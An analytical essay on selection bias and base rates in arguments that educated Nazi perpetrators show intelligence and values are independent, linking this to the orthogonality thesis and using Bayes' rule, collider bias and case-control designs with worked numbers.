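# Selection effects and base rates in the argument from educated perpetrators

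## The argument from educated perpetrators

Many of the people who organised mass atrocities had university degrees, and some writers conclude from this that a person's intelligence has no bearing on what he or she values. This is the argument from educated perpetrators, where a perpetrator is anyone who ordered, organised or carried out mass violence or terrorism. The usual example is Nazi Germany, particularly the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), which from 1939 combined the Nazi security police with the SS intelligence service and organised much of the Holocaust. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*, which adapts an article of Wildt's, two thirds of them had attended university and nearly one third held doctorates. *Generation of the Unbound* (2002),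 a summary of his study, describes them as part of Germany's normal bourgeois elite, not failures at the edges of society.

In *The Conundrum of Complicity*, the historian Konrad Jarausch (2002), several of whose relatives worked under the regime, traces the outrage at such figures to an implicit assumption that academics should not only know more than others but "behave in a more humane manner". Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, find a similar unspoken assumption about computers, that better performance will bring better morals, and the RSHA seems to refute both.

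### The steps of the inference

Few people write the argument out in full. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many perpetrators held university degrees, and some held doctorates.
2. People with degrees have more ability than most, where ability means general skill at reasoning and reaching goals.
3. So some very able people did terrible things.
4. Their actions show what they valued.
5. If ability improved people's values, able people would be scarce among the perpetrators, and they are not scarce.
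6. So ability and values are unrelated in humans.
7. So ability places no limit on values, in humans or in anything else that can reason.

Facts about particular people are enough to support the argument through line 3. But "not scarce" is a claim about proportions, which a list of perpetrators can't establish, and the last line is about every possible mind. A reader who has granted that some very able people did terrible things may not notice how much the later lines add.

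Some people who make the argument draw stronger conclusions from it than others. The psychologist Haim Ginott passed on a letter that a school principal, a survivor of the camps, gave to teachers every year. In the letter, as reproduced in Teaching History Matters' *So I Am Suspicious of Education* (2012), the principal had seen "gas chambers built by learned engineers" and asked the teachers to help their pupils become human. The principal's point is a modest one about schooling, that reading and arithmetic do not make anybody humane.

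The philosopher and theologian Glenn Peoples names Joseph Goebbels, Hans Frank and other educated Nazis in *Education and Morality*. He concludes that education only makes people more resourceful in doing what they already wanted to do. He writes that a violent chimp that is given a gun and taught to shoot is, more or less, an educated evil chimp. He adds that uneducated soldiers objected to horrific orders more often than educated ones did, but he gives no figures for this comparison of rates. One reader complained that his opponents believe in a general tendency, so he needs statistics rather than a handful of names. Another pointed out that being educated, being smart and being intelligent are different things. Both were right, and Peoples conflates education with being smart in the post's subtitle, where he asks whether *smarter* people are more virtuous.

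### The orthogonality thesis

The last line of the inference resembles the orthogonality thesis, a claim from the theory of artificial intelligence that Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. For someone saving money to visit an old friend, the money is an instrumental goal and the friend's company is probably a final one. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would want steel only as a means of making them.

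Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final ...". By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't include moral insight, so he can allow that a paperclip maximiser lacks something a fully rational being would have and still call it extremely intelligent.

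The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle, and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with nearly any of the remaining goals.

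Bostrom supports his thesis with conceptual arguments, not examples of human wrongdoers. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. If David Hume was right that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire, learning more about the world will not by itself supply new goals either. (Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong.) He also describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. If so, a survey of humans, including wrongdoers, covers very little of the range of minds his thesis is about.

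Armstrong, on the other hand, begins with examples of people. He calls scientists and mathematicians the stereotype of high intelligence and says their ethics have been "all over the map". His examples of genuine evil are the Nazi mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, the physicist Philipp Lenard, the bomber Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. He says only that such examples "hint" at independence, and his main argument doesn't rely on them. It starts from AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that pursues whatever reward it is given. But he chose these four men for what they did, and he notes that few scientists have ever been in a position to show real evil. Judging independence from such examples would require knowing how the others would have behaved in that position.

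### Three conclusions and the evidence each needs

"Intelligence and values are independent" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that some highly able people pursue gravely harmful ends, and one sound case is enough to establish it. Otto Ohlendorf commanded one of the mobile killing units in the Soviet Union and told the Nuremberg tribunal that he was responsible for the murder of 90,000 people. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team, the American prosecutor Telford Taylor still remembered Ohlendorf's precision and apparent intelligence fifty years later. A courtroom impression doesn't measure ability, but there are so many other candidates that it would be unreasonable to doubt the claim. The claim is also significant. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must follow a principle of respect for the freedom and well-being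 of others. Anyone who takes this as a prediction about behaviour must explain cases like Ohlendorf's.

The no-correlation claim is that, across people, ability and moral conduct or values are unrelated. This takes participation rates, meaning the share of each group who became perpetrators. Imagine a country of a million adults, of whom 100,000 are very able. Suppose that 1% of the very able become perpetrators and 2% of everyone else:

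- very able perpetrators: 1% of 100,000 = 1,000
- other perpetrators: 2% of 900,000 = 18,000

Very able people in this country are half as likely as others to take part, yet a historian who wanted 221 very able perpetrators for a book could find four times that many. From the cases alone, a reader could not tell this country from one where the rates are equal, or one where very able people are more likely to take part. Jarausch similarly complains that research on the German professions, which had some 350,000 members, concentrates on perpetrators and so does not establish how far its findings apply to the group as a whole.

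No sample of humans could establish the any-goal claim, that high ability can go with any final goal, including goals no human has ever had. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The claim also doesn't depend on how ability and kindness are correlated in humans. Every able person in history might have been kind because humans share a brain design and an evolutionary past, and a sand-counting superintelligence could still be possible. Able humans might also be evenly split between the kind and the cruel, while some stranger goal turned out to be incompatible with high intelligence. Settling the question requires an argument about how goals and reasoning fit together in any mind, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* suggests that a vastly able agent would realize that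 some things are not worth doing, while Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, rejects an objection based on objective moral facts.

### Degrees, test scores and skill

All three claims are about ability, but the evidence is mostly about degrees. A degree shows that a university admitted someone and that the person passed its examinations. An intelligence test score shows how well someone solved a set of reasoning problems compared with other people. Skill at a task, such as running a police department, comes largely from practice and may not carry over to other tasks. Degrees, high test scores and skill tend to go together in large populations, which is why education is an imperfect sign of ability, but an individual can have one without the others.

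A degree is a weaker sign of ability where politics affects who graduates. Jarausch describes German graduates of the Weimar years as largely male, and in 1933 the new government capped Jewish enrolment at 1.5%. Politics could also affect what kind of work earned a degree. Hans Rössner, who ran the RSHA's desk for culture and art, had a degree in German studies. In *Knowing No Limits*, a review of Wildt's book, Arndt (2007) reports that Rössner's dissertation deplored Jewish influence on the circle around the poet Stefan George. A dissertation like that is evidence of some ability, but also of the values that are supposed to vary independently of ability.

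Writers on the RSHA often move between these things without acknowledging it. Yad Vashem's *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, another review of Wildt, calls the men "unusually well educated, capable and ambitious" all together. Arndt writes that organising genocide on such a scale "required intellect". Perhaps it did, but this infers ability from the crime, and the argument needs a measure of ability that is independent of the crime. Success at state-backed mass murder is mostly evidence of skill at a task and of the state's support.

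Bostrom's "intelligence" is skill at planning in general, which matches none of the three. It may not even put people in a single order. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts an agent as more intelligent than before only if it has gained on at least one of them and lost on none. If that standard is used to compare different people, a lawyer with a doctorate and a self-taught mechanic probably can't be ranked.

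### The view that smarter people behave better

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends the opposite view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He acknowledges that some Nazis had doctorates, but writes that they were "mostly mediocrities", resentful of first-rate colleagues like Max Planck and David Hilbert, who found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. He describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter people.

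This is the argument from educated perpetrators in reverse, and it has the same weakness. A list of admirable physicists, like a list of murderers, is not a random sample. There is at least one more exception, Lenard, whom Armstrong names and who had a Nobel Prize in physics. The Allies also owed part of their scientific strength to Nazi laws that, by Jarausch's account, drove Jews out of public posts and the professions. We cannot tell which side a physicist would have chosen if the regime had not expelled him for his ancestry.

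Aaronson's considered position is milder than his war story. In what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", he argues that intelligence and goals may point in quite different directions, but not at a full right angle. He accepts that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. Data on crime and test scores bear on this claim about tendencies much more directly than either list of names.

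### The charge of shifting between forms of the thesis

Aaronson says that he rejects the thesis "in its practically-relevant version", which implies that there is another version. Some critics think that the thesis's defenders argue for a weak form, in which strange combinations of intelligence and goals are *possible*, and then draw conclusions that need a strong form, in which you can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson calls the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI doom.

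The critics can cite plenty of wording in their support. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes intelligence and final goals as "independent variables" and then explains this as the claim that any level of one could be combined with any form of the other. These are different claims. For example, nearly any adult height could go with nearly any weight, yet tall people weigh more on average. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Orthogonality thesis*, also treats them as one claim. Bostrom, soon after stating the thesis as a claim about what is possible, refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals" that the thesis implies. Armstrong says that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. He seems to mean that few combinations are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all of them are about equally likely. The name adds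 to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" for variables that do not correlate.

Bostrom also says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, limits the claim to the "logical design space" of possible agents and leaves open what human researchers will want to build. So the charge applies better to the vocabulary than to the reasoning in Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers, which do argue for possibility.

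Even the word "possible" is ambiguous. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal can hold in any given environment, from a weak thesis, that for nearly any pairing there is some environment where it can hold. The paper's counterexamples count only against the strong thesis.

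Critics also conflate the forms. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This objection has some force against the no-correlation claim. But Bostrom claims only that the separation is possible, and his claim covers artificial minds that need not have evolved.

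The argument from educated perpetrators involves the same confusion. People cite Ohlendorf in reply to someone who doubts that intelligence and values are unrelated, but his case refutes only the claim that very able people never commit atrocities.

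## How overrepresentation is calculated and what it can show

Wildt's two-thirds figure for the RSHA is the share of perpetrators who were graduates. It does not measure the share of graduates who were perpetrators, which could be very small even if most perpetrators were graduates.

### From one share to the other

Imagine a country with a million men, of whom 30,000 are graduates. A thousand of the men become perpetrators, including 300 graduates. In this country 30% of perpetrators are graduates, but only 1% of graduates are perpetrators. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts one share into the other:

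P(perpetrator | graduate) = P(graduate | perpetrator) × P(perpetrator) ÷ P(graduate)

The bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability that a man is a perpetrator given that he is a graduate. The rule comes from counting the 300 graduate perpetrators in two ways. Their number is 30% of the 1,000 perpetrators, and it is also the graduates' participation rate times the 30,000 graduates. Equating the two and solving for the rate gives 0.30 × 0.001 ÷ 0.03 = 0.01, or 1%.

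Dividing both sides of the rule by P(perpetrator) gives something more useful:

P(perpetrator | graduate) ÷ P(perpetrator) = P(graduate | perpetrator) ÷ P(graduate)

The right-hand side is the representation ratio, here 30% ÷ 3% = 10. The left-hand side is the graduates' participation rate divided by the average man's, here 1% ÷ 0.1%, which is also 10. The representation ratio therefore shows that graduates in this country took part ten times as often as the average man (and about 14 times as often as men without degrees). It doesn't show what share of graduates took part, because the total number of perpetrators cancels out of the equation, and it doesn't show why graduates took part more often.

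### What goes into the ratio

To end up on a list of known perpetrator leaders, a man has to hold a post from which he can order killings, he has to be willing to order them, and some court, archive or historian has to preserve his name. Graduates and other men may differ at each of these stages. The differences are easiest to follow in odds, where a share of 70% is 70 to 30, or 2.33. The working formula is:

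odds that a known perpetrator leader is a graduate = odds in the population × ratio for reaching a senior post × ratio for willingness × ratio for entering the record

Each ratio is the graduates' chance of getting through a stage divided by other men's chance, counting only the men who got through the earlier stages. The formula multiplies these ratios, and that condition makes it exact. Only the willingness ratio bears on values, and it measures them imperfectly because a man's willingness also depends on what he expects to happen if he refuses.

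In an invented example, graduates are 3% of men and hold 70% of senior posts. If they are as willing as their colleagues to lead killings, 70% of the senior officials who lead killings will be graduates. The table shows a country where graduates in senior posts are half as willing (10% of them lead killings, against 20% of other senior officials) but twice as likely to be recorded when they do.

| Stage | Graduates | Other men | Graduate share |
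|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 30,000 | 970,000 | 3% |
| Hold a senior post | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Lead killings | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| Enter the record | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Although the graduates are half as willing, they are still 54% of the killing leaders, about 18 times their share of the population. But the record overrepresents graduates, so a historian who works from it finds that 70% of the known leaders had degrees. Equal willingness and an unbiased record would have produced the same figure.

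Most of the overrepresentation comes from the senior posts. Graduates in this country are about 75 times as likely as other men to reach one, so they would have to be about 75 times less willing to take part in the killing for their share of its leaders to fall to 3%. This is a problem for the fifth line of the inference, because ability could improve people's values a great deal without making able people scarce among the perpetrators.

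Dividing the observed odds by the other three terms in the formula also gives the willingness ratio. If those terms are unknown, the same 70% is compatible with graduates being half as willing, equally willing or twice as willing.

Epidemiologists do this kind of division when patients are missing from a study. In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) compared deaths from COVID-19 among hospital patients who used one of two kinds of inhaler, but some severely ill people never reached a hospital. The standard correction divides the observed odds ratio by a second odds ratio, calculated from each kind of patient's chance of entering the study. If a census covers all non-perpetrators equally well, that second odds ratio is the record term in the formula above.

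Bokern and colleagues knew how many people had died outside hospital but not how many had recovered there, so they tried four assumptions about the death rate. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.07, a slightly higher risk of death with one inhaler. The corrected figure ranged from 0.81 to 1.28 depending on the assumption. All four results were compatible with no difference, but the assumed number of unobserved recoveries determined whether the estimate showed a higher or lower risk. Researchers studying perpetrators often have less information, since an unrecorded killer may not appear in any register of deaths or hospital stays either.

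### Studying only the perpetrators

Selection on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they have the outcome that needs explaining. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) took some well-known arguments built this way and added the cases they had left out.

Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown quickly while tightly controlling workers, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 where unions were free and strikes legal to 4 where the government banned or wholly controlled unions, or where violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In this wider sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing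 ones. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher.

In East Asia alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation. Geddes points out that growth there was unusually high, so choosing countries by region was almost the same as choosing them by growth. Something similar may happen when a writer chooses Nazi Germany as the test case because its perpetrators were so well educated.

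Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign military threats help to bring about revolutions, which rested mainly on France, Russia and China. She looked at nine Latin American countries that she thought met Skocpol's other conditions. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, one followed by a revolution (in Bolivia), and two revolutions without a recent defeat. She doesn't claim to have disproved either argument. She thinks studies of selected cases are good at showing how something came about and at suggesting causes, but can't test those causes. By that standard, a study of the RSHA can explain how a law graduate came to run a killing unit, but it can't show whether law graduates were more or less likely than other people to do so.

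Studying only ruthless officials cannot show whether ability and ruthlessness are related. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 officials, of whom 200 are able and 200 are ruthless, including 40 who are both, and it promotes everyone who is either. A historian studies the 200 ruthless officials, all of them promoted, and finds that 40 were able. The historian would find the same in a second ministry with the same size and promotion rule, where 440 officials are able, 200 are ruthless and 40 are both. But ability and ruthlessness are unrelated in the first ministry, where 20% of the able officials and 20% of the rest are ruthless. In the second, only 9% of the able officials are ruthless, compared with 29% of the rest.

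The closest published parallel is a dispute about suicide terrorism. Robert Pape collected every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001, 188 in all, and found that 178 were aimed at making a state withdraw its forces from what the attackers considered their homeland. He concluded that occupation raises the risk of suicide terrorism. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, applied Bayes' rule to his numbers. Pape reported that there had been 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period, but his data did not cover the motives for the 3,967 that did not involve suicide. Two extreme assumptions about those attacks give opposite answers:

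- If occupation motivated none of them, then all 178 attacks motivated by occupation were suicide attacks, against 10 of the other 3,977.
- If occupation motivated all of them, then only 178 of 4,145 attacks motivated by occupation were suicide attacks, against all 10 of the others.

Ashworth and colleagues conclude that the difference in risk could be anything from −0.957 to 0.944, on a scale from −1 to 1. (The upper figure looks like an error, since their own counts give 0.997, but correcting it strengthens their case.) Pape replied in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) that the accusation of sampling on the dependent variable was inaccurate. His critics wrote in a rejoinder that his data are "consistent with essentially any view" about the effect of occupation. The 188 attacks alone are not enough to determine that effect.

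The same critics describe a world in which religious extremists are a small minority of terrorist groups and use only suicide tactics, while other groups sometimes use them. Nonreligious groups could still carry out most suicide attacks, so a low religious share of the attacks would not mean that a religious group was unlikely to use suicide tactics. The same reasoning counts against Aaronson's remark that the Nazis with doctorates were mostly mediocrities. First-rate scientists are rare, and would be rare among Nazis even if they had joined at the same rate as everybody else.

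### People promoted for either of two traits

Comparing ruthless officials with colleagues who were not ruthless can still mislead if the historian can only find files on people whom the ministry promoted. In the original ministry, that is 360 officials: 40 both able and ruthless, 160 only able and 160 only ruthless. Among them, 20% of the able officials are ruthless, compared with 100% of the rest. Ability therefore seems to protect strongly against ruthlessness, although the two are unrelated among the ministry's 1,000 officials.

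Collider bias, also known as Berkson's paradox, can arise when people are selected by a collider, which is a common effect of two things. For example, promotion is a collider if either ability or ruthlessness can lead to it. Anyone promoted without ability must have been ruthless, so looking only at promoted people creates a link between the two traits that doesn't exist outside that group. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a medical example, which assumes that gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Students who read 10,000 randomly chosen patient charts find no link between them. Students who read only the rheumatology clinic's charts find that patients with gout are less likely to have rheumatoid arthritis, and conclude that gout might protect against it.

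Collider bias may also affect real data. Among older people and people with chronic diseases, obesity often appears to go with lower mortality, and *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that some researchers suspect collider bias is the reason.

The bias doesn't always run in this direction, but *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang, 2016) gives conditions under which it does. If both traits change the chance of selection in the same direction, and having both doesn't add more than their separate effects would suggest, the odds ratio among the selected people is never higher than the true one.

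A regime that particularly wants people who are both able and ruthless does not meet that condition. With the original proportions, a ministry of 10,000 officials has 400 who are both, 1,600 who are only able, 1,600 who are only ruthless and 6,400 who are neither. It promotes 20% of those who are both (80 people), 2% of those with only one trait (32 from each group) and 1% of those with neither (64). Among those promoted, 71% of the able are ruthless, compared with 33% of the rest. This time ability seems to go with ruthlessness, although the two are again unrelated in the ministry as a whole.

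The willingness term in the formula compares graduates with others only among people who already hold senior posts, and the regime may have chosen those people partly for their willingness. Perfect records on every senior official would give the correct ratio for senior officials, but that ratio could still result from the promotion rule rather than from any difference between educated and uneducated people in general.

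### Choosing the comparison group

*Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (2011) used police files covering 1906 to 1939 to show that Bengali terrorists of the anticolonial movement were better educated than the general population but less educated than the movement's nonviolent activists. Political activity of every kind tends to be more common among people of higher status, so almost any group of activists will look educated beside the general public. Among the activists, those with better prospects had more to lose by turning to violence. Whether education appears to go with terrorism in Bengal therefore depends on which group the terrorists are compared with.

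The invented country in the table works the same way. Its killing leaders are 54% graduates.

Graduates make up 3% of all men, which gives a representation ratio of 18. If the country has as many women as men and only 1% of the women are graduates, then 2% of all adults are graduates and the ratio relative to all adults is 27, even though the perpetrators are the same. Such ratios combine the effects of access to power and willingness to misuse it.

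Compared with all senior officials, 70% of whom are graduates, the ratio is 0.77, so graduates are underrepresented in this comparison. It comes closest to addressing the question of values, because every senior official had the opportunity, but the promotion rule may have distorted the result.

Seventy of the country's 30,000 graduates, or about one in 430, led killings. Comparing these 70 with all graduates could show whether some kinds of graduate, such as lawyers, were more likely to lead killings than others, although lawyers might have had better access to the relevant posts. The comparison can't show the effect of having a degree, because everyone in it has one.

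Some researchers use several comparison groups. In *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals*, Gambetta and Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world to find out whether engineers were overrepresented. They also looked at how common engineers were in nonviolent Islamic groups and in extremist groups that weren't Islamic. If engineers were equally common among nonviolent Islamists, for example, something about Islamist politics would explain the overrepresentation better than something about violence.

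Ashworth and colleagues note that even a full list of terrorist attacks would leave out the groups with similar grievances that never turned to terrorism. A list of people who committed atrocities likewise leaves out the officials who could have taken part but didn't, and they are usually the hardest to find.

### When the denominator is unknown

Sometimes a complete personnel list survives, as it does for Argentine officers, but more often nobody knows how many people could have taken part. Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with rare diseases, and they often use a case-control study. They select people who have the disease (the cases) and a separate sample of people who don't (the controls), then compare how common some earlier exposure was in each group.

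Suppose a historian of the invented country has found all 130 killing leaders but has no idea that there were 1,000 senior posts. She draws a random sample of 87 senior officials who led no killings and finds 63 graduates and 24 others. The calculation goes as follows:

- odds of a degree among killing leaders: 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17
- odds of a degree among the controls: 63 ÷ 24 = 2.63
- odds ratio: 1.17 ÷ 2.63 = 0.44

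The true ratio of participation rates is 0.5, since 10% of graduate officials led killings and 20% of the others did. So the historian gets the direction and rough size of the difference right without knowing the denominator. The odds ratio overstates the difference because leading killings isn't rare among these officials. If the rates had been 0.1% and 0.2%, the odds ratio would have been almost exactly 0.5.

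She can't recover the 10% and the 20%. As Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, case-control data don't reveal how common the outcome is in the population, because the researcher decides how many cases and controls to include. That number has to come from another source. Sui and colleagues show that when the outcome is rare, they can estimate how often an exposure was necessary for it without the outside figure, with an error roughly proportional to how common the outcome is.

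How rare cases must be for the odds ratio to approximate the ratio of rates depends on how common the exposure is. Jun and Lee (2020), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, warn that the approximation can be poor when the exposure is uncommon among controls or very common among cases, which can easily be true of degrees. In their example, 10% of controls and 70% of cases have the exposure, and 1% of the population are cases. The odds ratio is 21, while the true ratio of rates is about 19.7. The error is noticeable but would not change anybody's conclusion about graduates.

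The historian can avoid the approximation by sampling from *all* senior officials, including the killers. She should then find about 70 graduates for every 30 others, which makes the odds ratio 1.17 ÷ 2.33, or exactly 0.5. Jun and Lee call this case-population sampling. They find it ironic that earlier statisticians described such controls as contaminated, since including the cases makes the ratio easier to identify.

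Jun and Lee apply the design to drug gangs in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, using a survey of 223 gang members and census data on boys and men aged 10 to 25. About 90% of the gang members were not in school, compared with 46% of those in the census data. After adjusting for race, age, religion and other traits, they estimate that being out of school makes a young man at most 15 times as likely to join a gang. They treat this as an upper limit because joining a gang may itself lead a boy to drop out, and because boys with less family support may be more likely both to leave school and to join. The lower limit is 1, meaning no effect. Anyone studying educated perpetrators likewise has to consider whether the degree came before the political commitment and whether a third factor, such as a wealthy nationalist family, led to both.

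The method also works for political behaviour. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, combined surveys taken at mass demonstrations in Russia with detailed population data. Professionals employed by the state were significantly less likely to protest against electoral fraud than those in private firms. She estimates that another 90,000 people would have protested if state professionals had turned out at the private-sector rate. A survey of the crowd alone could have found many state employees without showing this difference.

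All of these calculations depend on the controls being typical of the people they represent. In a well-known study of coffee and pancreatic cancer, the controls were other hospital patients of the same doctors. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that those patients may have cut down on coffee because of their own illnesses, which would make the cancer patients' coffee drinking look unusually high. A historian could make the same mistake by using only officials who left memoirs as controls. If graduates in the invented country are twice as likely to leave one, the odds of a degree among the controls double to 5.25 and the odds ratio falls from 0.44 to 0.22. Graduates would then look about a fifth as willing to kill as their colleagues, when they were half as willing.

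## Entry rules that give graduates the senior posts

In the invented country, graduates were overrepresented among the leaders of the killing mostly because they held senior posts. German graduates had a similar advantage in getting such posts, because the state's entry rules kept most men without a law degree out of its senior administration.

### From school to a senior post

Senior officials in German ministries and provincial governments belonged to the higher civil service. The usual route into it had four stages:

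1. A pupil passed the Abitur, the school-leaving examination that gave access to university.
2. He studied law for at least three years and passed the first state examination.
3. He spent about three more years as a trainee in courts and government offices, for little or no pay.
4. He passed the second state examination and could then apply for a permanent post.

Someone without the Abitur could work in a ministry all his life, but normally in a lower grade. There were exceptions, and the Nazi government made more for its supporters. A law of April 1933 also let it dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, so the graduates who remained were people the regime was prepared to keep.

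The Gestapo, the secret state police, was a state authority with the same system of grades. Trained lawyers could enter it near the top, while detectives had to work their way up. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team, most of its senior men had been professional police officers. But Paul (1995) titled his case study of regional Gestapo leaders *Ganz normale Akademiker* ("quite ordinary graduates"). Both descriptions could be right if lawyers usually ran the regional offices and career detectives held the senior posts beneath them. One of the lawyers, Alfred Schweder, argued in his 1937 dissertation that the Nazi state needed a highly "dynamic" police, and later headed the Gestapo in Bremen.

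Law graduates could enter the higher service without a doctorate. Jasch and Kreutzmüller point out in *The Participants* that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. So a modern reader who sees "Dr." before an official's name will probably overestimate how unusual he was among his colleagues.

He was still unusual among Germans. Jarausch puts the number of people in the professions at 350,000. Even if all of them had been men with degrees, they would have made up less than 2% of the more than 20 million adult men in Germany in 1933. Some of them had no degree and some graduates worked outside the professions, but the true share was probably around 2%.

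### The men at Wannsee

Jasch and Kreutzmüller's book is about the fifteen officials who met in a villa on Berlin's Lake Wannsee in January 1942 to discuss the "Final Solution". Ten of them had attended university and eight had doctorates. Eight had studied law, which the editors say was not uncommon at the top of the public administration, then or now.

Most of the graduates represented civilian offices. Nine of the fifteen men at the meeting came from ministries, the Nazi Party's central office or the civil administration of occupied Poland, and all of them except Martin Luther of the Foreign Office had been to university. The other six came from the SS and the police, and only two of them, Rudolf Lange and Eberhard Schöngarth, had been to university. Neither Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting and ran the RSHA, nor Adolf Eichmann had a degree. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo,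 had not finished secondary school.

The dates when the men joined the Nazi Party fit the same explanation. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller, eight of the fifteen joined only after Hitler came to power, five in the rush of 1933 and three after the party reopened its membership in 1937. Only three of the ten graduates had joined before 1933, compared with four of the five men without a university education. It seems that a graduate could reach the conference through his profession, while a man without a degree usually needed the Nazi movement.

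Fifteen men are too few to establish this, and joining late doesn't show reluctance. Lange, for example, joined late and commanded mass shootings in Latvia. But one would expect this pattern from the entry rules, and the opposite pattern if degrees had been especially common among the most committed Nazis.

### Wildt's 221 leaders

Wildt's study of the RSHA provides the best evidence on a larger group. About 3,000 people worked at the office's headquarters in Berlin, including secretaries and junior officials. Some 400 of them ran a desk, a group of desks or a whole department. *Generation of the Unbound* mentions about 400 biographies, but the published percentages cover 221 people who worked in the leadership more or less continuously.

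The sample therefore leaves out people who held a leading post only briefly. If two thirds of the 221 people in it were graduates, that is about 147. The share of graduates among all 400 would then be 37% if none of the other 180 or so were graduates, and 82% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible. But people who stayed were probably better suited to the work than people who left, so the 221 may be more committed than the leadership as a whole.

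The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team gives these shares, here with approximate numbers:

| Qualification | Share of the 221 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Abitur | more than three quarters | at least 166 |
| University | two thirds | about 147 |
| Doctorate | nearly one third | about 70 |

According to the adaptation of Wildt's own article, one third of the 221 leaders held doctorates, or half of those who had studied. Arndt writes that two thirds of the men attended a university and "50 percent received doctorates", which sounds like half of all the leaders. That would mean three quarters of the graduates had doctorates rather than half, so Arndt's 50% must refer to the graduates.

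The accounts also differ on whether two thirds of the leaders finished a degree or only attended university. If some dropped out, the share with degrees was a little below two thirds.

More than half of the graduates had studied law or political science. About 22%, or some 32 people, had studied humanities such as history, German literature or theology. Of the leaders, 77% were born after 1900, so they were under 40 when the office opened in 1939, and most had been too young to fight in the First World War.

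Most of them came from modest backgrounds. Only about a quarter had a parent who had been to university, and 60% were from the lower middle class, the sons of craftsmen, small businessmen, technicians or middle-ranking officials. Very few Germans went to university at the time, and a craftsman's son who took a doctorate had less help from his family than a professor's son did, so his degree is probably better evidence of ability. The RSHA is therefore a reasonable source of examples for the existence claim, even though doctorates were easier to get.

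### Overrepresented compared with whom?

Two thirds is more than 30 times the graduates' share of adult men, but it isn't high for senior officials. Suppose that 90% of the men in comparable posts in an ordinary ministry were graduates, which is plausible where the rules required a degree. The odds of a degree would then be 9 to 1 in the ministry and 2 to 1 in the RSHA, less than a quarter as high. Graduates would therefore be underrepresented in the RSHA. The 90% is an assumption, but the same would be true for any ministry figure above two thirds.

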